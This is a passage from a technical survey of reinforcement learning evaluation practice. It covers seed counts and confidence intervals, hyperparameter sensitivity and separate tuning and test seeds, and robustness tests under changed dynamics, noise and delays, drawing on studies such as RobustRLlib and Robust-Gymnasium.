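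They also found that reliably estimating the median would take 50 to 100 runs per game. For the interquartile mean, bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs and roughly accurate with ten or more. They advise against significance tests because a yes-or-no result leaves out the size of the difference, and readers may take "not significant" to mean "equal". An interval shows both the size and the uncertainty, but using one does not reduce the number of runs needed. If the interval for a difference includes zero, it is still unclear which method is better.

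### The cost of ranking algorithms

Ranking many algorithms takes many comparisons, and each one can produce a false positive. Eight algorithms form 28 pairs. If all eight were equally good, tests at α = 0.05 would produce 1.4 false positives on average. The usual correction divides α by the number of comparisons. For 28 comparisons, this raises z_α/2 from 1.96 to about 3.12, and the number of runs given by the power formula doubles.

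In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) measured how many runs it takes to rank algorithms reliably. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times each on each of 14 small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or crossing a grid. That was enough runs to treat the resulting averages as the true averages. They then sampled from these runs to simulate 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task, and counted how often the bootstrap confidence intervals missed the true averages.

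One study concluded that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and task. One weighting of the tasks gave valid intervals from just over ten runs, but only because they were so wide that they could not separate the algorithms. Even with 100 runs and equal weights, the average interval was 0.15 wide, on a scale where scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs, because no algorithm led on every task and several were close overall.

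The recommended minimum for bootstrap intervals therefore ranges from 10 to 100 runs, largely because the studies used them for different purposes.

| Study | Quantity | Minimum runs |
|---|---|---|
| *How Many Random Seeds?* | Difference between two averages, one task | 20 |
| Colas and colleagues | The same, with several shapes of distribution | 50 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Interquartile mean over 26 games | About 10 per game |
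| Jordan and colleagues | Averages of eight algorithms over 14 tasks, all correct at once | 100 per task |

Ten runs is the most quoted figure and the easiest to misapply. It holds for the interquartile mean of 260 pooled scores, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters. An applied study with one building and ten runs has only ten scores, so the minimum of 20 or 50 runs is more relevant. Jordan and colleagues chose the ordinary mean because someone who needs a reliable algorithm cares about the failures that the interquartile mean drops.

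### Testing hypotheses instead of ranking

Jordan and colleagues propose that researchers give less weight to rankings and more to scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. A ranking can show that a method scored well, but not why. Of the 144 empirical NeurIPS 2022 papers they surveyed, 91% compared the performance of methods and 35% included a scientific test.

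Jordan and colleagues studied methods of exploration. One approach gives the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Another starts each episode in a state the agent has rarely visited. The researchers asked whether these methods improve the policy everywhere or only in the states the agent often reaches, rather than ranking the methods by return. They used a grid of four rooms, small enough to calculate the best achievable return from every square, with a reward of 5 ten steps away and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. Across 100 runs per method, the agents with varied starting states improved over more of the grid. Choosing starting states uniformly at random worked about as well as favouring rarely visited ones, which suggests that the benefit comes from the variety of starting points. None of the methods came close to the optimum. The researchers suspected that this was because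 the learning rate never decreased, but left that for another experiment to test.

The proposal does not avoid the problem of statistical power. The exploration experiment used 100 runs per method, which was feasible only because the grid was tiny, and Jordan and colleagues concede that scientific tests are not always easier to analyse. But researchers can choose a question with a large expected effect or a measurement that takes little compute. For example, a team with enough compute for only one long run could pause the agent at several points, try each exploration method briefly from the same saved state, and measure the change. Those measurements would describe one agent's learning and might not hold for other runs.

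A second objection is that findings from a small grid may not hold for a neural network that controls a building. Jordan and colleagues accept that the network adds its own effects, and they still see a role for benchmarks in checking that an idea works at a larger scale. The objection is stronger for an applied study, because a building owner wants to know whether the new controller will use less energy than the present one, and knowing why an algorithm explores well does not answer that. The owner still needs a performance comparison, but comparing two controllers takes far fewer runs than ranking eight.

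Faster simulators also weaken the argument that more runs take too much computing time. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, with a simulator that runs on a GPU. On one task, a PPO run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes. At that speed, 100 runs would take about 22 hours and 1,000 runs nine days. Applied researchers whose simulator is a detailed building model, or whose agent is a large language model, cannot run experiments this fast.

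### What three to five runs can support

The CRAX team used this speed to train eight algorithms with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks, and measured how the 95% interval narrowed as they added seeds. On average, the interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. They describe the gains after five as small on most tasks, and used ten seeds for their main results. With ten, the interval extended about 5% to either side on the easiest tasks and still 30% on the hardest.

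Five seeds can still be too few, even though each additional seed improves the estimate less. If two methods each have an interval of ±22%, their averages must differ by about 31% before the difference is significant. In the CRAX study, three seeds were not enough to rank the methods for most of training. On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. The researchers could not have detected this from three seeds alone, since they estimate the interval from those same three scores.

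With very few runs, a rank test also cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, however large the difference between methods. With three runs per method, the six ranks can be divided between two methods in 20 ways, all equally likely if the methods do not differ. In two of these, every run of one method beats every run of the other, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With five runs per method there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

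A t-test can reach significance with three runs, but only for large gaps. If scores are normally distributed, 80% power requires a true gap of about three standard deviations with three runs per method, or two with five. At Verma's standard deviation of 5 points, these gaps are 15 and 10 points. For SAC and TD3, Colas and colleagues estimate that five runs would require a larger gap, roughly three to four standard deviations. In the memory comparison, three paired seeds could support only gaps of about 20 points or more.

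Three to five runs can establish a large effect. In *MLToolBench*, for example, the new method led by 21 points on familiar tasks and its score barely varied between seeds, so sampling error cannot plausibly explain the lead. The same number of runs cannot establish a gain of 2 or 3 points when scores vary by 5 points between runs, or show that two methods are equal. If a team removes part of its controller and five runs show "no significant loss", that part may still add several points to the score.

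Small samples reveal least about the risk of failure, which matters most to someone who will train only once. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards in language models, calculates that an outcome that never occurs in eight runs could still have a true rate of up to 37%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, a method that succeeds in all five runs could still have a failure rate of up to 52%, and one that succeeds in all three could have a failure rate of up to 71%.

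## Sensitivity to hyperparameters and to the way they are tuned

The comparisons in the previous section keep each method's hyperparameters fixed and vary only the seed. Researchers usually choose those hyperparameters by training with many settings and keeping the one that scores best. The reported score therefore depends on that search as well as on the method.

Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

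- how much the score changes when the settings change;
- how much a method depends on a new search in each environment;
- how many settings the researchers tried before they reported a score.

A controller's score can depend heavily on its hyperparameters even if the controller never needs retuning. For example, it may work at only one learning rate, but that rate may work in every building. Another controller may need a different learning rate in each building, but three trials are always enough to find it. Readers can't tell from a published score of 90 whether the team tried five settings or five thousand.

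### How much scores change with the settings

In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu tried a range of values for 7 to 11 hyperparameters of PPO, SAC and DQN, with five seeds each. The tasks included pendulums, grid worlds and simulated walking robots. The worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. PPO's clip range limits how far an update can move the policy. Researchers rarely tune it, but it could determine whether a four-legged robot learned its task. One or two hyperparameters had most of the influence in each environment, but which ones they were differed between environments.

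Performance averaged over five seeds changed gradually as a hyperparameter's value changed, which makes a search feasible, although single runs were much less predictable. Eimer and colleagues also found almost no complex interactions between hyperparameters on the two tasks where they checked. *AutoREC* (2026), an applied study whose agent builds equivalent circuit models, suggests otherwise. Its published tuning trials include similarly good agents with quite different exploration schedules. *AutoREC* attributes this to interactions between hyperparameters, but bases that conclusion on five selected settings.

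Hyperparameter settings can affect scores more than random seeds do. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied ten algorithms that learn only from fixed datasets, and tried about 200 settings for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more across settings than across seeds in 92% of combinations, or 83% with outlying settings excluded. Among the best quarter of settings, the two spreads were similar, so the choice of seeds can easily determine which good setting ranks first. The relative effects of settings and seeds may differ for agents that explore, because their seeds also affect the data they learn from.

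### How much a method depends on retuning

Hyperparameter settings from one environment are useful in another only if they perform well in both. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether they do with about 108,000 training runs on 26 Atari games. They trained DER and DrQ(ε), two agents designed for short training, for either 100,000 steps or 40 million frames (about 10 million steps).

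For each hyperparameter, they ranked the values they tried by performance and measured how much each value's rank moved between conditions. They divided that movement by the largest possible movement and averaged the result over the values. A score of 0 means the order never changes, and a high score means the hyperparameter probably needs retuning when conditions change.

The best values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, which is unsurprising because both descend from Q-learning. They mostly did not carry over from short to long training. For example, Adam's epsilon, a small constant used mainly to prevent numerical errors, often needed retuning for longer training. The best values carried over least between games, and the best batch size on Kangaroo could be the worst on Gopher.

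Ranks do not show how much performance a user loses by keeping one setting. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure that loss. They first put the environments on a common scale:

Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

Here p(e, h) is the average return during learning in environment e with setting h, and p₅(e) and p₉₅(e) are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the scores observed in that environment. The hyperparameter sensitivity of an algorithm is then

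Φ = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(e, h)

where |E| is the number of environments. The first term picks the best setting separately for each environment and averages the scores. The second averages each setting's scores over all the environments and picks the best average.

In an invented example with two environments, setting A scores 1.0 and 0.4, and setting B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Someone who can retune for each environment uses A in the first and B in the second, for an average of 0.95. Someone who must choose one setting for both gets an average of 0.70 with either. The sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25. If B had scored 0.5 and 0.3 instead, A would be best in both environments and the sensitivity would be zero, even though A and B would score very differently. An algorithm that does equally badly with every setting also has zero sensitivity, so the measure means little without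 the scores.

Adkins and colleagues also define the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, which is the number of hyperparameters that a user must retune to get nearly all the benefit:

d = n − k

where n is the number of hyperparameters and k is the largest number that can stay at their best shared values in every environment while the average score remains at least 95% of the fully retuned score.

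In the example, the threshold is 95% of 0.95, or about 0.90. Say A and B differ in learning rate and batch size, and A is the shared setting. If A with B's learning rate scores 0.88 in the second environment, the average is (1.0 + 0.88)/2 = 0.94. This is above the threshold, so retuning the learning rate alone is enough and d = 1. The measure matters in practice because algorithms have gained more and more hyperparameters. By the team's count, DQN has 16, Rainbow 25 and DreamerV3 41, excluding network design.

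The team used these measures to test a common belief about normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside an algorithm so that they have similar sizes in different environments. In theory, this lets one hyperparameter setting work well in more environments. They compared plain PPO with six normalised variants on five simulated robots. For each algorithm and robot, they tried 625 settings of four hyperparameters and ran each setting 200 times, which came to more than 4.3 million runs in total.

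No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Three variants rescale the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average choice, and all three raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity. The score rose more than the sensitivity for the version that standardises each small batch of data, but less for the two that divide by a range of percentiles. Rescaling the observations may have reduced sensitivity slightly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to tell. Compressing the prediction targets of PPO's value network lowered the score.

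The best shared score equals the retuned score minus the sensitivity, so it falls whenever the sensitivity rises more than the retuned score does. By these estimates, the two percentile versions improve PPO for someone who can retune it for each robot but make it worse for someone who cannot, and a table of tuned scores would show only the improvement.

The results come from five similar robots, and the team left out settings that made training break down in more than 10% of runs. The measure also depends on which environments the researchers choose. Adding several easy environments where every setting does well would make an algorithm appear less sensitive.

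Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, propose judging each algorithm by its performance with the single hyperparameter setting that works best across all tasks. A version of DQN called DeepQ looked reliable when tuned separately on each of six small tasks, but with one setting for all six, it did worse than random actions on two of them. Researchers often save computing time by tuning on a few tasks and keeping the result for the rest, but this did not solve the problem. When the team chose settings on two random tasks out of the six, the ranking of four algorithms changed greatly depending on which two tasks were used.

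### Methods that keep one setting

Some recent algorithms aim to make retuning unnecessary. One of these, Dreamer, learns a model of its environment and practises in imagined scenarios. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (2025) that Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. One task, finding diamonds in the video game Minecraft, took about nine days of continuous play, according to Scientific American (2025). At that rate, a search over 50 settings would take more than a year of play, which an algorithm that needs no retuning would avoid.

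*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) tested another such algorithm, MR.Q, on 118 environments from four benchmarks, with ten seeds and one hyperparameter setting. MR.Q converts every kind of observation and action into the same internal format, and divides rewards by their average size so that the same learning rate suits games with large and small scores. It came first on two benchmarks, which use the same 28 control tasks but provide sensor readings in one and camera images in the other. A specialised method did slightly better on the third benchmark, and Dreamer did better on the fourth, Atari, with a network 40 times larger than MR.Q's. But Dreamer failed to learn the dog and humanoid control tasks.

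These results are compatible with those of Obando-Ceron and colleagues, who doubt that any single setting can perform strongly in every environment. One setting can have a high average over many tasks and still fail on a few, and a user applying the method to one building needs to know whether it fails in that building.

Designers can also arrive at a fixed setting by tuning it on the benchmarks themselves. When Fujimoto and colleagues made MR.Q's internal model predict one step ahead instead of several, the algorithm's score rose slightly on one robot benchmark and fell considerably on Atari. A designer who had tested only on the robots might have kept the change. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a successor to MR.Q that also uses one setting everywhere, but with several values changed. For example, the weight on one part of the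 training objective is 20 times as large. The best evidence that a setting is general is therefore its performance on tasks that its designers did not use to choose it.

### How researchers search for settings

The traditional method is grid search, which tries every combination of a few values. It quickly becomes expensive, since three values for each of seven hyperparameters make 2,187 combinations. Eimer and colleagues compared three automatic alternatives:

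- Random search draws complete settings at random from specified ranges.
- DEHB starts many short training runs, continues only the promising ones, and creates new settings by recombining good ones.
- PB2 trains several agents side by side and periodically replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones that have altered hyperparameters, so the settings can change during training.

With a budget equal to ten full training runs, these methods could match or beat the best single run from manual sweeps that used 125 runs. Later experiments covered harder tasks, including procedurally generated video games. The published settings of the leading algorithm for those games came from 810 tuning runs, while DEHB achieved a slightly better average rank with 64 runs. Random search was competitive on small budgets but used larger ones less effectively.

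### Tuning seeds and test seeds

Researchers use tuning seeds to choose hyperparameter settings and new seeds, called test seeds, to measure the chosen setting. They separate the two for the same reason they separate training data from test data. A model can score well on its training examples by memorising their quirks, and a search can favour a setting that had lucky initial weights or early discoveries with the tuning seeds. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds keeps that luck out of its measured score.

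The highest score in a hyperparameter search is partly luck, as it is when picking the best of several trained policies, so it tends to overstate how well the chosen setting performs. The overstatement grows with the number of settings tried. If every setting has a true average score of 50 and single runs have a standard deviation of 5, the best of ten settings run once each will score about 58 and the best of 100 about 63, but both will average 50 on new seeds.

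In real experiments, the settings chosen by tuning can perform badly. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, in which a motor must swing a two-part arm above a line. Each step adds one penalty point, up to 500, so lower scores are better.

| Tuning seeds per setting | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
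| 3 | 76.2 | 381.1 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 | 89.2 | 116.8 |
| 10 | 156.0 | 464.8 | 108.3 | 100.1 |

When DEHB tuned on a single seed, the settings it chose performed more than four times worse on new seeds. DEHB looked better than random search on the tuning seeds but was much worse on the new ones. This may be because DEHB tries more settings for the same budget, so it has more chances to find one that does well by luck. PB2 had an even larger gap on a pendulum task, where its score worsened from 77.8 on the tuning seeds to 840.7 on new ones.

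Using three tuning seeds instead of one narrowed the gap in several cases, but not for DEHB on Acrobot. With more than three, test performance generally got worse. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over more seeds makes the search harder. Tuning on more seeds therefore does not replace a final test on new seeds.

Tuning on the test set may do less harm in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language models and chose settings using either separate validation data or the test data. Tuning on the test data usually raised scores only a little, and the rankings barely changed when every model was tuned that way. Their explanation holds only if the real differences between settings are larger than the accidental differences between datasets. The equivalent condition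 often does not hold in reinforcement learning, because luck in a single training run can outweigh the difference between two settings. Fregonara and colleagues also consider it unfair to compare a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data. A reinforcement learning paper makes a similar comparison when it reports its own method on the seeds used for tuning and competing methods on new seeds.

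The analogy with test data is limited, because an engineer can deploy the policy that a lucky tuning seed produced if it also performs well in new episodes.

Tuning with too few runs can also lead to a wrong ranking of algorithms, even when the final measurement is precise. Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times at every hyperparameter setting on six small tasks, then sampled from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers. With each task tuned separately and three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 47% of simulated papers on Acrobot and 7% on Cartpole. With 30 runs per setting, it was still wrong in 22% on Acrobot.

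Choosing one setting for all six tasks was more reliable. Each setting's score was then an average of 18 runs instead of three. After 250 new runs per task with the chosen settings, the overall order was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. The order on individual tasks was less certain.

Using different seeds for tuning and final evaluation takes little extra effort. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) used four seeds to choose its settings and 12 new ones for its main results. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) chose its settings on three development seeds, froze them, and reported results on five others. It also states that no run was repeated because of its score.

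### Reporting the search budget

Evaluating the chosen settings on new seeds removes the exaggeration, but the tuning budget still affects the results because a longer search also finds settings that really are better. In the study by Omi and colleagues, most of the gain on robot-control datasets came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A paper that stops at 25 trials may therefore find good settings for every algorithm and still rank them differently from a paper that continues to 200.

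To judge a tuned score, a reader needs to know how the search was done: the hyperparameters and their ranges, the search method, the number of trials, the number and length of runs per trial, the rule for choosing the winning configuration, and the seeds used for tuning and for final evaluation. Omi and colleagues recommend reporting most of these, along with which hyperparameters affect performance most. Eimer and colleagues add that every method in a comparison should have the same tuning budget, since a new method can appear better just because the others were tuned less.

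Some papers already report much of this. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that each search used 200 trials, with different seeds from those used in the evaluation. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* gave every method a similar number of tuning runs by testing fewer values of each hyperparameter when a method had several to tune. Many papers provide a table of only the final values, which lets another team repeat the training but not judge how much searching a new task would take.

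### Why applied studies are exposed

A benchmark researcher can tune hyperparameters again whenever the task changes, but the owner of a deployed system may not be able to. If an agent learns directly in an occupied building and each trial needs a full year of weather, 25 trials run one after another would take 25 years. The owner has to use settings from a simulator or another building, and so cannot get the best score that local tuning would give.

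Hyperparameters that work for one task can fail on another that looks similar. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes training a PPO agent to park a car. The agent could not learn parallel parking with the settings that had worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking, even after the researchers adjusted the reward. It needed different learning rates, more stored experience, larger batches and longer training.

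Applied papers may also have too few runs to identify the best setting. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) trained agents to assign doses in simulated early-stage drug trials. With one learning rate, the share of trials that identified the correct dose ranged from 53.8% to 58.1% across five seeds, and a comparison with a second learning rate did not clearly show which was better. The study recommends reporting sensitivity to training settings as a robustness analysis instead of presenting only the configuration with the highest reward.

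Many engineers would reply that tuning is a normal part of their work, since they also adjust conventional controllers for each site and do not consider them unreliable for that reason. This is fair when a team has a good simulator of each site, budgets for a search in it, and tests the result on new seeds. The retuned score then reflects the performance the customer will get, and a sensitive algorithm with a high score may be a better product than a less sensitive one with a lower score. Automatic search has also made this kind of tuning easier.

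Retuning may not be practical in reinforcement learning. An engineer can often adjust a conventional controller while it runs and soon see the effect, but changing a reinforcement learning hyperparameter usually means training again, and each result depends partly on the random seed. A company may accept this for one large cooling plant, but if it has 10,000 small buildings, it probably needs settings that work without a separate search at each one.

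Omi and colleagues tested a compromise for that second company. They took the best 10% of trials from earlier environments and used the median value of each numerical hyperparameter as the default for new ones. Across 25 environments not used to choose these values, the interquartile mean was 0.47 with a software library's defaults, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 after full tuning. The new defaults therefore gave about half the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new task. An applied paper could report its own method's results under all three settings, so that owners who cannot retune know what to expect.

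## Testing a trained policy under changed conditions

Once a team has chosen a method, its hyperparameters and one good training run, the team has a single fixed policy. The building or robot that this policy controls will differ from the simulator and keep changing as parts wear and sensors drift.

Researchers usually train a policy in the nominal environment, freeze its parameters, and then change one factor, such as gravity in a robot simulator, by larger and larger amounts. They run the policy for several episodes at each setting and plot its score against the size of the change. A flat curve means the policy tolerates the change, and a sudden drop shows where it stops working. Retraining at each setting would instead test whether the method works on other task instances.

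*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested policies trained with D4PG, a descendant of DDPG, by varying properties such as the length of a pole balanced on a cart, the friction under a walking robot's feet and the size of a humanoid's head. In many cases, the change made a fully trained policy fail completely.

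Some studies also apply the disturbance during training. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this in-training evaluation and the frozen-policy test post-training evaluation. When they added noise to the observations or actions of PPO agents on HalfCheetah, scores fell faster if the noise appeared only after training. In-training evaluation measures whether an algorithm can learn despite a disturbance, which is useful to an engineer who expects that disturbance. The frozen-policy test can also measure how a policy performs under changes that nobody prepared for.

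### What can change, and how

Chen and colleagues classify environment shifts by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. The table below lists their six sources of shift, each with one of their test settings and an invented example about a heated building.

| Source | What differs | Setting in RobustRLlib | In a heated building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The effect of the same action in the same state | Gravity at 60% to 140% of normal | A window stays open all winter |
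| Observation | The information that reaches the policy | Random noise on every sensor reading | A thermometer reads 2 °C too high |
| Action | The command that reaches the equipment | A constant added to every motor command | A valve never opens beyond 80% |
| Reward or cost | The feedback used for learning | Random noise on the reward | The electricity meter miscounts |
| Timing | When readings arrive or commands take effect | Commands delayed by 8 milliseconds | Commands reach the boiler ten minutes late |
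| Appearance or goal | The look of the scene, or the target | A target moved by 25 cm | Tenants want 23 °C instead of 21 °C |

Reward shifts need a different test because a frozen policy no longer uses the reward. Chen and colleagues disturb the reward during training and then evaluate the resulting policy in the nominal environment.

A shift from any of these sources can take several forms. The thermometer's error could be random noise that changes with each reading, a fixed offset, or a drift that grows over the winter. It could be adversarial, meaning someone chooses each false reading to do as much damage as possible. It could also coincide with another fault, such as the stuck valve. RobustRLlib can simulate all of these.

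In an adversarial observation test, a program searches for the readings close to the true ones that most change the policy's action. Two policies in the same test therefore face different disturbances, whereas a fixed offset is the same for both. Gu and colleagues also used a language model as the adversary. They gave it a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and it produced false readings for a four-legged robot trained with PPO. These readings lowered the score more than uniform random noise did.

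Disturbances of the same numerical size can differ in severity. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compares HalfCheetah scores that Gu and colleagues published. The PPO policy scored 5,751 without noise, 901 when noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 was applied to its observations, and 3,790 when the same noise was applied to its actions. An error of 0.10 may be large for a sensor and small for a motor, so the policy does not necessarily tolerate faulty motors better than faulty sensors.

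### Worst case and average

Much of the literature on robust reinforcement learning aims for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

where

- π is a policy;
- P is the transition function of one version of the environment;
- 𝒫 is the uncertainty set, the collection of environments that the policy should withstand;
- J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π in environment P.

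The inner step finds the environment in which a given policy does worst, and the outer step chooses the policy whose worst result is highest. The alternative is to maximise an average, Σ w(P) J(π, P), where the weights w(P) sum to 1 and set how much each environment counts. Domain randomisation, a common training method that draws new physical parameters for every episode, aims to maximise such an average.

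The following invented example shows why the choice matters.

| Policy | No change | Mild change | Strong change | Equal-weight average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 80 | 65 | 50 | 65 | 50 |

If a paper tested only the nominal environment, A would look better. B has the better worst case and the higher equal-weight average, but that average reflects expected performance only if normal conditions, mild change and strong change are equally common. If the system spends 80% of its time in normal conditions, 15% under mild change and 5% under strong change, A averages 90 and B about 76.

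More generally, if m and s are the shares of time under mild and strong change, A's average exceeds B's by 20 − 25m − 50s. With no mild change, B has the better average only if strong change takes up more than 40% of the time. Even when A's average is higher, an owner might choose B if a score of 20 means a broken robot, because good performance on other days would not repair it.

Some papers report the percentage of the nominal score that a policy keeps. Under strong change, policy A keeps 20% and policy B keeps 62.5%. This measure can favour bad policies, since one that scores 10 in every condition keeps 100%.

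The worst-case objective can also make a policy too cautious. A third policy that scored 52 in every condition would beat B by 2 points in the worst case but score 28 points lower in normal conditions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that worst-case solutions tend to be overly conservative, and point to "soft-robust" methods that relax the objective. Another compromise is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

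Tests can only approximate the worst case. A test at ten levels of gravity leaves out the levels in between, so the true minimum may be lower than any of the ten results. Noise tends to make the worst case look worse than it is, because the lowest of several noisy scores is partly bad luck. Researchers should therefore retest the policy under the lowest-scoring condition with new episodes.

Training for the worst case often takes the form of a game between two agents. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains one agent to control a robot and another to disturb it. The controller tries to maximise the return, and the adversary tries to minimise it. The agents take turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trains. Training is unstable because each agent's progress changes the other's task, and the paper's main contribution is to steady it by combining several estimates of the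 return. Although the training aims at the worst case, the robustness curves show the average return over a range of environment properties.

### From a list of difficulties to shared benchmarks

In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues described nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning in the real world. In 2020, they turned most of these into software that adds difficulties such as delays, noise, faulty sensors and changed physics to simulated control tasks. They tested the difficulties separately, then combined mild versions of them. At the "easy" level, observations and actions arrived three steps late, rewards arrived ten steps late, and each sensor had a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out. This level also added random noise and slightly changed the robot's body or the pole's length. Each of these settings had left performance close to the best achievable when tested alone. The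 table gives D4PG's average scores out of 1,000.

| Combined difficulties | Pole on a cart | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

These agents trained with the difficulties present, so the scores measure how well D4PG learns under them, not how well a policy trained in a simulator without them would perform once they were introduced. The scores also show that several problems that are harmless individually can be serious in combination.

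Researchers used this software to test general-purpose algorithms. Those who designed algorithms specifically for robustness usually built their own tests. Gu and colleagues complain that these tests can be narrow or fitted to the proposed algorithm. Their benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, offers more than 60 tasks and lets researchers disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment at chosen times. In their experiments, algorithms designed for robustness also performed poorly. One of them, OMPO, did much worse when gravity and wind varied than when they stayed constant.

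### RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib, which shares two authors with Robust-Gymnasium, compares many more of these algorithms. It contains 17 robust methods and six standard ones. Some learn online, by interacting with a simulator, and others learn offline, from a fixed dataset. In the standard control tests, Chen and colleagues trained each method with five seeds, froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. They rescaled the scores so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference scores for each task, often those of a random policy and an expert.

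The 273 test conditions, which they call perturbation configurations, belong to three experiments:

- 220 conditions change one factor at a time, at four levels of severity, in tasks that involve walking, handling objects, navigation and driving.
- 44 conditions compare different kinds of disturbance on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.
- 9 conditions belong to the experiment on combined shifts.

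The first experiment compared 14 robust methods with the six standard ones. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher on average at the mildest level of change, but this advantage was smallest, at 5.1 points, at the most severe level, where a user would need it most. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew.

Some of this advantage comes from the underlying algorithms, because most robust methods add a mechanism to an existing algorithm, and some start from a stronger one than others. For example, three offline methods that train on futures generated by a learned model beat the average of the six standard methods by 9.8 points. But all three build on an algorithm called IQL, which they beat by only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). The two families of online methods beat their own base algorithms by 5.5 and 6.6 points, and both intervals excluded zero.

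Even in those comparisons, the amount of training differed. ATLA and ATLA-SA, which train against an adversary that falsifies observations, trained for about 5 million steps, while the PPO agents they were compared with trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA paper used it. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from longer training.

The second experiment tested whether a method is most robust to the shifts it was designed for. Among online methods, ATLA-SA did best under disturbed observations, its intended target, and also under disturbed actions. DR-SAC, which adds domain randomisation to SAC, did best under changed dynamics, as intended, and also under delayed commands. Among offline methods, the best one depended on the source of the shift. A method's intended target is therefore a reasonable first guess about its strengths,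 but the method may also have others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one simulated robot, so other methods could do best elsewhere.

To test combined shifts, Chen and colleagues evaluated the strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline method, RORL, under realistic mixtures of changes adapted from two earlier robotics projects. On Hopper, delaying commands by one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) lowered the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that corrects itself too late falls over. On Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target, moving the target by 25 cm lowered the score by about a quarter. Changed dynamics lowered scores even more on both tasks. With all the changes combined, both methods scored less than half their nominal score, and lower than under any single change.

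In another test, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer by more than 30 cm. In each of 14 conditions, one factor, such as the friction of the handle or the delay of commands, lay outside the range used in training. Straining the arm's joints against their limits incurred a cost, with a budget of 20 per episode. SPiDR-PPO, which penalises risky behaviour when the physics is uncertain, succeeded in 99.6% of episodes and stayed within the budget in 84%. PPO with domain randomisation also succeeded in 99.6% of episodes but never stayed within the budget.

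The second policy's training objective included no safety limit, so the policy did not fail at anything it had been trained to do. But a table of success rates would have shown the two policies as equally robust, and a user who relied on it to choose between them might have damaged the arm.

### How far a robustness claim extends

Wibowo and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness should cover only the changes that researchers actually tested. To describe those changes precisely, they break one step of interaction into its parts:

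p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Each factor on the right corresponds to something that can change:

- p(s), at the start of an episode, is the distribution of starting states. It changes if a robot starts in a different room.
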